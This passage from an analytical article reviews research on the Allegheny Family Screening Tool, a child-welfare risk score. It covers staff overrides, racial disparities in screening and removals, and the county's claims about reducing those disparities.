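Staff decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. When a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals, compared with about 30% when it was right or too high. Caseworkers, who never see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low and for 15% of the others. Staff were just as likely to investigate referrals that should have been mandatory screen-ins even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made a visible difference only at the top of the scale, where staff were less likely to screen in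 a referral if its correct score was lower than the displayed one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. But staff could see the family's real history in the county's records, so a screener who never looked at the score could have produced much the same pattern.

Staff took some account of the tool. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but the mix changed. For referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch.

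The cause of the jump is less clear. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff screened in these referrals at the same high rate whether or not the mandatory flag appeared. If the flag had caused the jump, the rate should have been lower where the fault had hidden it. Most of these referrals still displayed fairly high scores, which may have been enough to lead staff to screen them in. The researchers also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history in general.

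The fault did not affect referrals at random, which further limits the test. Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of a screen-in were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A score that is too low should not make an investigation more likely, so these families probably differed in some way the model missed. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were also about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score was too low, which supports this explanation.

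De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, after the launch, staff screened in slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. Among referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the screen-in rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children. Staff therefore did not seem more willing to follow the tool when a child was Black. In the later paper, which selected referrals somewhat differently, the rate fell from 68% to 62% for referrals with a Black child and from 59% to 53% for the others.

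### Overrides of the mandatory screen-in

Staff screened out between about a fifth and two fifths of cases with a Version 1 placement score of 18 or more, by different estimates. The lowest estimate comes from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a study led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers.

| Source | Cases counted | Share that staff screened out |
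|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Flag displayed, to December 2017 | 34% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Flag displayed by mistake | 43% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Correct score of 18 or more, with or without a flag | 29% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Correct score of 18 or more, with or without a flag | 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Children with a correct score of 18 or more, to May 2018 | 21% |
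| The county | Referrals during the whole of Version 1 | 39% |

The figures vary partly because one study counted children and another counted referrals, or one used the displayed flags and another used the correct scores. The 21% is probably too low because the data behind it overstated how many children staff investigated.

Supervisors overrode 43% of mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all displayed flags, but it is not clear that they were more likely to override a flag that should not have been there. Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 referrals with a mistaken flag, so the margin of error on the 43% is about 15 percentage points either way.

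Their regression points in the opposite direction. Referrals flagged by mistake had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in compared with similar referrals without a flag, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. The first result has a p-value of 0.02, which is above the researchers' strict cut-off of 0.01. It is still the best hint in these studies that staff sometimes relied on the tool too much, though it concerns the default rule more than the score.

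### The tool alone against staff with the tool

Cheng and colleagues compared staff's real decisions with what would have happened if the software had made them. Under their hypothetical rule, every child with a score of 15 or more would have been investigated, and nobody else. They chose 15 because the software labeled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the rule would have screened in about as many children as staff did. They applied it to GPS referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, using the correct scores.

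In April 2022, shortly before the researchers were to present the study at a conference, county employees told them that the numbers identifying individual children in their data contained errors, and that the county had a better way to identify families with open cases. The researchers reran the whole analysis on new data and published the results within days as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

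| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Original data: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In both the original and corrected versions, the racial gap would have been more than twice as wide if the tool had decided alone. The corrected data also show the pattern that the Associated Press had reported, in a story carried by the Pulitzer Center, of mandatory flags falling disproportionately on Black children. In those data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had a placement score of 18 or more.

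The corrected comparison has a new weakness because the overall screen-in rates are no longer similar. The rule would screen in 58% of children, while staff screened in about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their hypothetical rule to match the staff's overall rate. They found that the tool alone would have screened in 66% of referrals with a Black child and 51% of other referrals, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for staff.

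#### How staff narrowed the gap

Cheng and colleagues also broke down the original data by whether staff agreed with the rule.

| Decision | Share of Black children | Share of white children |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tool and staff screen in | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Tool screens in, staff screen out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Tool screens out, staff screen in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Both screen out | 15.9% | 29.6% |

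(The paper gives 29.5% for white children in the third row, but its own totals require 19.5%. The first figure for white children also comes from those totals.)

Staff were somewhat more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one, whether the tool would have screened the child in or out. Of the children the tool would have screened in, staff screened out 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. Of those it would have screened out, staff screened in 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. The second and third rows seem to show staff treating Black families more leniently than the tool would have because the tool would have screened in many more Black children, which gave staff more of those decisions to reverse.

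The gap narrowed because staff often disagreed with the tool about both Black and white children. Frequent disagreement brings the two rates closer whatever the reason for it, and deciding by coin toss would have closed the gap completely. If staff had overruled the tool at the same rates for both groups, the gap in the original data would have been about 5 points instead of 9.

A range of 15 to 20 is wide, and Black children may have had more of the highest scores within it. But Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared referrals with the same score and type of allegation. Referrals with a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of being screened in, both before and after the launch. Staff produced a smaller gap than the tool would have, but these figures do not show that they did it by correcting the tool's treatment of Black families.

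#### Which was more accurate

Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered placement within two years or was re-referred within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the corrected data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier finding and wrote that they could no longer draw a clear conclusion either way.

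Staff investigated a much smaller share of children in the corrected data, which may explain the reversal better than anyone's judgment does. If most children have neither outcome, investigating fewer of them automatically raises accuracy. The comparison was also weak from the start, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledged, because it measures the tool's hypothetical decisions against what happened after staff had made real ones.

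#### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection is that the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the developers' stated aim of supporting human decisions and the county's assurance that it never automates them. When the AP story appeared, county officials likewise described the tool as a data-driven aid that workers can override, according to *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a digest from the National Criminal Justice Association.

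The objection holds against anyone who presents the gap of 18 or 20 points as something that happened to families. The comparison is still useful, because a county that wants staff to agree with the tool more often, as Allegheny did in 2019, needs to know what effect more agreement would have. Cheng and colleagues also mention critics' fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision.

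### What screeners knew about the tool

In July 2021, researchers from the same group interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched the screeners and two of the supervisors at work. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of them knew very little about how the score worked, even after years of using it. Several remembered training on how to run the tool, but few remembered being told which records it used or how it weighted them. One wondered whether a dead relative could affect a child's score.

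The county publishes long technical reports on the model, but it deliberately told its own staff little about it because it worried that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

Staff experimented with the tool. They bet on scores before running it, and ran it with and without a family member to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Another participant admitted to holding back when entering allegation types that might raise the score unfairly. Secrecy about how the tool worked was meant to prevent this.

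Many of the staff's guesses about what affected the score were right, including that earlier referrals and younger victims raised it. Others were wrong or out of date. Staff thought that more people on a referral always meant a higher score, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight. Some still attributed scores to welfare records, which the county had removed from the tool in 2018. One screener said that the allegation had no effect, but the score rose when the screener added a new allegation.

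### Why they departed from the score

When screeners overrode the score, it was mostly because they had information that the model did not. Kawakami and colleagues describe a case where the father's record seemed to have raised the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Screeners also discounted long histories that came from custody disputes. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the Cheng study, quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The ACLU wanted to remove permanent records of this kind from the model.

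Screeners overrode both low and high scores. Cheng and colleagues watched one recommend investigating a mother of four whose score was 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems. Another screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody.

Screeners were also trying to judge whether a child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the house, and several saw little use in a forecast of placement over two years. One pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely. Kawakami and colleagues quote a county deputy director who had explained the resistance differently in 2018, saying that screeners focused on the immediate allegation and would need time to trust that the score was meaningful. That may be true of some staff, but others understood what the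 score predicted and thought it was the wrong basis for the decision.

Staff knew that an analytics team reviewed overrides of the tool at monthly meetings, and several felt pressure not to override too often. Some said they had gone along with a high score against their own judgment. Some had also stopped sending feedback about scores they thought were wrong, because the replies only explained why the score was right.

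Staff may also underestimate the tool's influence on them. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one from "screen out" to "screen in" while a researcher was watching, even though the score was too low to trigger the default. All the supervisors and some screeners said they used the score when they were unsure, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry.

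Cheng and colleagues used the same interviews to explain the smaller racial gap. Five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while four screeners and three supervisors said a family's race played no part in their decisions. Staff also discussed cases across their cubicles, which the researchers thought might have evened out individual biases.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the period the statistics cover, when staff were using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown figures on the racial gap to staff before asking them about fairness, which may have shaped their answers. The breakdown above also shows that staff were not especially likely to overrule the tool in favor of Black families.

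### Recorded discussions in Colorado

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses transcripts of teams discussing 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool built with the same university center. Randomly selected teams could see a score.

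Teams discussed each referral before looking at its score. They welcomed scores that matched their view and dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, as staff in Allegheny did. When a high or low score surprised them, they usually looked for a reason why the tool was wrong, such as an old problem that the agency had already investigated. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed, and no significant association between scores and decisions.

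In Allegheny, by contrast, decisions shifted toward the scores after the launch. Differences in procedure are one likely reason. Douglas County's teams had usually made up their minds before they saw a score, and according to the tool's training materials, no score required a particular action. Allegheny has defaults for high and low scores and reviews how often staff override them. The Colorado recordings also date from soon after the tool's introduction there, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them.

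### Parents and professionals on predictive tools

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, including caseworkers, lawyers and 14 parents who had been through the system. Working independently of any agency, they asked whether predictive tools in child welfare should exist at all, a question that earlier academic studies had not put to the people affected.

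Most participants opposed the current tools because they expected the tools to worsen existing problems in child welfare. They suggested using the data in other ways, such as evaluating agencies and their workers, telling teachers and doctors when a report is unnecessary, or directing help to families before anyone calls a hotline. Some preferred changes that involved little or no technology.

These views concern predictive tools in general rather than the Allegheny tool specifically, and most participants lived in New York or California. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organization for affected parents, whose members may be more critical than most. They also reached few former foster children, who might worry more about cases that an agency misses.

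The county usually answers critics by saying that workers can override the score, which would probably not satisfy these participants. An override helps a family whose score is wrong, but many of the parents objected to the agency using its records to predict their behavior at all.

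## Studies of the tool's effect on racial gaps

A score that ranks Black and white children equally well can still widen the racial gap in investigations, for example if staff follow high scores for Black families and override them for white ones. Research by Alex Albright, cited in a 2023 draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found a similar effect in Kentucky, where judges responded differently to risk ratings depending on the defendant's race and the racial gap in bail without a cash payment widened.

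A score that ranks Black children less accurately than others, as the AFST did, can also narrow the racial gap if staff decisions would be even more uneven by race without it. The AUCs by race therefore can't show whether the tool changed how the county treats Black and white families. Answering that question requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool.

### The first Stanford evaluation

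In 2016 the county gave Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University a competitive contract to make such a comparison. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) examined accuracy, workload, racial differences and consistency between screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they compared about 31,000 children referred from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 referred from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months after the launch, when the software scored a referral only if a child on it already had a county record.

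The researchers adjusted for differences between the children and households in the two periods. They also ran an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the monthly figures before a change and checks whether the level or slope shifts afterwards. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons.

The workload did not grow. The share of children whom staff screened in had been falling while a broader reporting law brought in more calls, but it largely stopped falling after the tool's launch.

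Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the caseworker opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. The share of accurate decisions rose when the tool launched, for both Black and white children. Caseworkers don't see the score, so the rise suggests that screeners were choosing different families to investigate. Accuracy fell slightly for screened-out children. More of those aged four to six were re-referred within two months, probably because the county had stopped requiring field screens for that age group when it introduced the tool.

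Before the tool's launch, caseworkers opened cases for a larger share of investigated Black children than of investigated white children, and this gap later narrowed. The county attributed the change to a rise in cases opened for white children and a slight fall in the share of Black children investigated. NCCPR (2019), Richard Wexler's advocacy group, accepted that disparities had fallen but objected to the way they fell. Anyone who thinks investigations mostly harm families has little reason to welcome a gap that narrows because more white families have open cases.

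The evaluators treated an opened case as the main sign that an investigation was well chosen, and the racial gap narrowed on this same measure. The improvement faded over time for Black children but lasted longer for white children. If an opened case means that staff chose well, part of the narrowing came from the tool's benefit fading for Black families.

The evidence about who gets investigated is weaker. Before the launch, screen-in rates were falling faster for Black children than for white children. After the launch, the decline largely stopped for both groups, more noticeably for Black children. Staff investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children than they had on average before the launch, but the share might have fallen further if the earlier trend had continued. The evaluators found no large or consistent differences between racial groups in how the measures changed.

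### The second Stanford evaluation

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 20,000 children referred from late October 2019 to March 2021 with the same 31,000 children from before the launch. More than three years separate the two groups, and the pandemic covered most of the later period. The evaluators warned that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of other policy changes, and that it was very hard to know what would have happened without COVID-19.

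As a check, they looked at CPS referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. A change that appears in both GPS and CPS referrals probably has a cause other than the tool.

The share of children in GPS referrals who were screened in rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because staff investigated more of those under the high-risk protocol. Among children investigated after GPS referrals, the share whose families had a case opened fell by 8 points, or 20%. That share also fell by 18.4% after CPS referrals, so the tool probably had little effect on it. The share of children who were removed from their homes within 180 days fell by 2.7 points after GPS investigations and by 1.5 points after CPS referrals. If the CPS figure shows what would have happened anyway, the tool and the rules around it account for only about 1.2 points of the GPS decline.

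Racial gaps in the screening and case-opening decisions generally narrowed. Among the 180-day outcomes, some gaps narrowed and others widened. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that racial differences had generally shrunk but not disappeared.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave a more optimistic summary in September 2023, reporting that the gap had shrunk by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals. Only the reduction for case openings was statistically significant, so the true reduction for removals could be much smaller than 100%, or zero.

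### Comparing changes in the two groups

Katherine Rittenhouse of the University of Texas at Austin led the most detailed study of these gaps. Its other two authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST and still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in a data consulting company. The latest version appeared in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026.

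Rittenhouse and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

If a staff shortage lowers both groups' screen-in rates by 3 points, the two changes cancel out, and only differences between the groups' changes remain.

The analysis covered 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. A referral counted as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. Before the tool's launch, the screen-in rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black referrals than for white ones. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points narrower, a reduction of 31%. Among referrals with the same Version 3 score and similar allegations, reporters and children, the gap narrowed by 48%, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

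The effect was strongest at scores of 18 to 20, where the software usually defaults to "screen in". The gap there was initially 9.2 points and narrowed by 6.0.

#### Which families the county treated differently

A racial gap can narrow because the county intervenes less with Black families or more with white families. In the published coefficients, the reason differs by stage of the process. The first row below comes from the 2026 article, and the other two come from the June 2023 draft, in which Rittenhouse and colleagues measured changes relative to CPS referrals.

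| Outcome | Change for Black referrals | Change for white referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screen in the referral | Down 4.0 points | Down 0.7 points (not significant) |
| Caseworker opens a case after an investigation | Down 1.6 points (not significant) | Up 3.5 points |
| A child enters placement within three months, after an investigation | Down 1.9 points | Up 0.6 points (not significant) |

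Staff investigated Black families less often than before and white families about as often. The white families they investigated were more likely to have a case opened, which is consistent with the first Stanford evaluation. But screen-in rates for the highest-scoring referrals rose after the launch, and the 2023 draft notes an apparent increase for high-scoring white referrals in particular.

#### Removals and the comparison group

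For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues also used CPS referrals as a comparison group, as the second Stanford evaluation had. If the racial gap in removals shrank equally after CPS and GPS referrals, the cause would have to be something other than the tool, such as a change in the courts. They therefore subtracted the change in the CPS gap from the change in the GPS gap. This comparison starts in 2015 because earlier CPS records no longer exist.

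| Gap in removals within three months, Black minus white | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS referrals | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | −1.9 |
| CPS referrals | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | −0.2 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −1.6 |

(These figures follow from the unadjusted coefficients, and rounding accounts for the last digit.)

Adjusted for the type of allegation and other details, the estimated reduction is 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The simpler comparison, which leaves out CPS referrals but uses data back to 2010, gives a reduction of 1.9 points, which is well within that threshold.

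#### What the method assumes

The screening result depends on the assumption that the racial gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers saw no consistent trend in the years before the launch. But the first Stanford evaluation found that screen-in rates were falling faster for Black children just before the launch, so some narrowing might have happened anyway. The effect was concentrated among referrals with the highest scores, which makes the tool a more likely explanation, because a background trend could produce the same pattern only if it mainly affected those referrals.

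The study also assumes that nothing else changed how staff screened families when the tool launched. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening or investigation. But the new field-screen rule and the call screeners' larger role in decisions came with the tool, and either could have affected Black and white families differently. The CPS comparison does not solve this problem, because CPS referrals never go through a screening decision.

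CPS referrals may be an imperfect match for GPS referrals in other ways. The share of CPS referrals with no substantiated allegation rose from 79% to 88% for white referrals and from 76% to 87% for Black referrals, while the share of GPS referrals that led to an investigation with no substantiated allegation fell. The two kinds of referral were therefore changing in different ways. This does not refute the method, which requires only that their racial gaps would have moved in parallel without the tool.

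The yearly estimates raise doubts about how long the effect lasted. The overall screening gap fell sharply in the launch year and then widened again, but the reduction among high-risk referrals persisted through 2019.

#### Whether decisions improved

A county could narrow the gap by overlooking Black children in danger or by investigating white families needlessly. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this by counting both kinds of mistake, using two definitions of a needless investigation. The percentages are shares of all GPS referrals in each group.

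| Decision and later outcome | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child enters placement within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, but no child enters placement within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Screened in, but no substantiated allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure fell, and the researchers concluded that the tool had made both groups better off. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on placement and substantiation, which are official decisions, being reliable signs of harm. Among high-risk referrals, the share of investigations with no later placement rose.

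Missed placements fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, which the researchers see as a sign that staff added more high-risk white families to the investigations. In absolute terms, the declines are almost identical, at 3.3 and 3.2 per 1,000 referrals. The percentages differ because the starting rate was twice as high for Black referrals. The statistical evidence for the decline among Black referrals is also weak, because its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.09.

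The researchers also estimated the screening gap between Black and white children who had the same chance of placement within six months if left at home. Because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to children whom the county removed after an investigation, they calculated a range, assuming first that all of those children would have come to harm and then that none would. The gap fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points. By this measure, staff still investigated Black children more often than white children at the same risk.

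#### How the figures changed between drafts

In the first draft, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) emphasized a narrower investigation gap among referrals with the highest scores. The county's best-known figures come from the June 2023 draft. In its summary of that draft, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the screen-in gap among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 points to 1.8, and that the removal gap among all investigated GPS referrals fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

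| Reduction in the Black-white gap | June 2023 draft | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Last referrals included | December 2020 | September 2019 |
| Screen-ins, all referrals | 2.1 of 10.9 points (19%) | 3.3 of 10.9 points (31%) |
| Screen-ins, same score and similar referrals | 2.7 of 5.9 points (46%) | 3.1 of 6.4 points (48%) |
| Screen-ins, highest scores | 8.8 of 10.6 points (83%), scores 19 and 20 | 6.0 of 9.2 points (65%), scores 18 to 20 |
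| Case openings | 5.6 of 6.1 points (91%) | Not included |
| Removals within three months | 3.1 of 4.3 points (73%), investigated referrals only | 1.7 of 3.5 points (48%), all referrals |

Most of these changes were already in the April 2024 draft, in which Rittenhouse and colleagues also stopped reporting case openings. The new removal measure is an improvement because it counts all referrals. A removal rate calculated only among investigated families can fall simply because staff investigate more children who are in little danger.

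The researchers dropped the last 15 months of data so that they could follow each referral for six months before the pandemic. That is a good reason, but dropping those months also made the overall result stronger. The gap before the launch is the same with or without them, so the difference in results must come from the dropped months. If referrals arrived at a steady rate, the screen-in gap in those months was roughly 12 points, at least as wide as before the launch.

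A change in the mix of referrals probably explains much of this. Among similar referrals with the same score, the gap after the launch was about the same in both versions (3.2 and 3.3 points). Staff do not seem to have gone back to treating similar families as unequally as before, but the overall gap still reopened.

### The Larimer County experiment

A randomized trial avoids most of these assumptions. Grimon and Mills's trial in Larimer County, Colorado, randomized whether staff could see a family's score. Families with visible scores should therefore have been similar to the others on average, apart from random variation, and any pandemic or policy change would have affected both groups.

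As described earlier, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when staff could see the score. Citing an earlier version of the paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also reports statistically significant reductions in the racial gap, of 50% for investigations and 56% for injury hospitalizations.

The figures for racial gaps must be imprecise, because fewer than 4% of the 4,681 children were Black. That is fewer than 190 children, or about 95 with visible scores and 95 without, so the margin of error on a change in the investigation rate is about 14 percentage points either way. A halving of the gap could be distinguished from chance only if the original gap were close to 30 points, unless the researchers' adjustments made the estimate much more precise or they grouped other children with Black children. The result for injuries does not have this problem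 because it uses the whole sample.

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that staff in the Larimer trial received the score purely as information, while Allegheny's software sets a default for the highest scores. The racial gap narrowed mainly among low-risk children in Larimer, whereas in Allegheny it narrowed most among high-risk referrals, where the default applies. The percentages in the two counties look similar, but the tools seem to have produced them in different ways.

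The trial's results suggest that seeing the score freed staff to concentrate on other details of the allegation. The same could happen in Allegheny, but Allegheny has many more Black families and a default rule, so finding out would require a trial there.

### Why the tool alone could have a wider gap

These studies are compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding that the tool alone would have produced a much wider gap than staff who used it, because they use a different baseline. The Carnegie Mellon researchers compared staff using the tool with a hypothetical tool that makes every decision, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff before they had it. The findings can both be true if the gap is widest for the tool alone, narrower for staff without the tool, and narrowest for staff who use it.

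A hypothetical county shows how staff could narrow the racial gap in their decisions by consulting a tool whose scores have a wider gap. Half of the county's Black families and 30% of its white families have high scores.

| Who decides | Screen-in rate, high scores | Screen-in rate, low scores | Black families, overall | White families, overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | Black 60%, white 50% | Black 45%, white 35% | 52.5% | 39.5% | 13 points |
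| Staff with the tool | 65% for both | 40% for both | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
| Tool alone | 100% for both | 0% for both | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

Before the tool is introduced, staff in this county screen in Black families 10 percentage points more often than white families with the same score. With the tool, staff treat families with the same score alike, which removes that part of the gap. The rest of the gap exists because a larger share of Black families have high scores, and it grows as decisions depend more on the score. The gap is therefore widest when decisions depend on the score alone.

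The real data partly match this account. The gap between Black and white referrals with the same score roughly halved in Allegheny, and staff decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool launched.

The example also shows that pushing staff to agree with the tool more often can widen the racial gap. If they screened in 80% of high-scoring families and 20% of low-scoring ones, regardless of race, the gap would grow from 5 points to 12. Such a county might accept the wider gap if the scores reflect real danger, but it could not promise that more agreement would always reduce disparities.

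### The county's claim that gaps are shrinking

In its April 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services states in a heading that the tool is "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". There is better evidence for "not increasing" than for "reducing". None of the studies found that introducing the tool widened the overall screening gap, although the second Stanford evaluation found that some later gaps had widened.

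The county has reasonable evidence that the gap narrowed in the first three years, especially among high-scoring referrals, but its review overstates that evidence. The review's main text includes the 83% reduction for scores of 19 and 20, but the review omits the 19% reduction for all referrals. A note under its summary table describes every figure as relative to the baseline Black-white gap, but the 46% reduction listed for screen-ins is the reduction among similar referrals with the same score.

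The same table repeats the Stanford figures of 32% and 100% but omits the marks in the county's 2023 summary showing that neither was statistically significant. The review also implies that the researchers used unaffected referrals as a comparison group for the screening result, which they could do only for case openings and removals.

The county also overstates the studies' independence. In its 2023 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists the work of Rittenhouse and colleagues among "other independent studies", although the tool's developers took part in it. They disclose their involvement, and it doesn't make the results wrong, but the study's agreement with the Stanford evaluation is weaker evidence than agreement between two outside teams would be.

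The present tense of "reducing" is the hardest part of the claim to defend, because by April 2024 the most recent Allegheny referrals in any of these studies were three years old.
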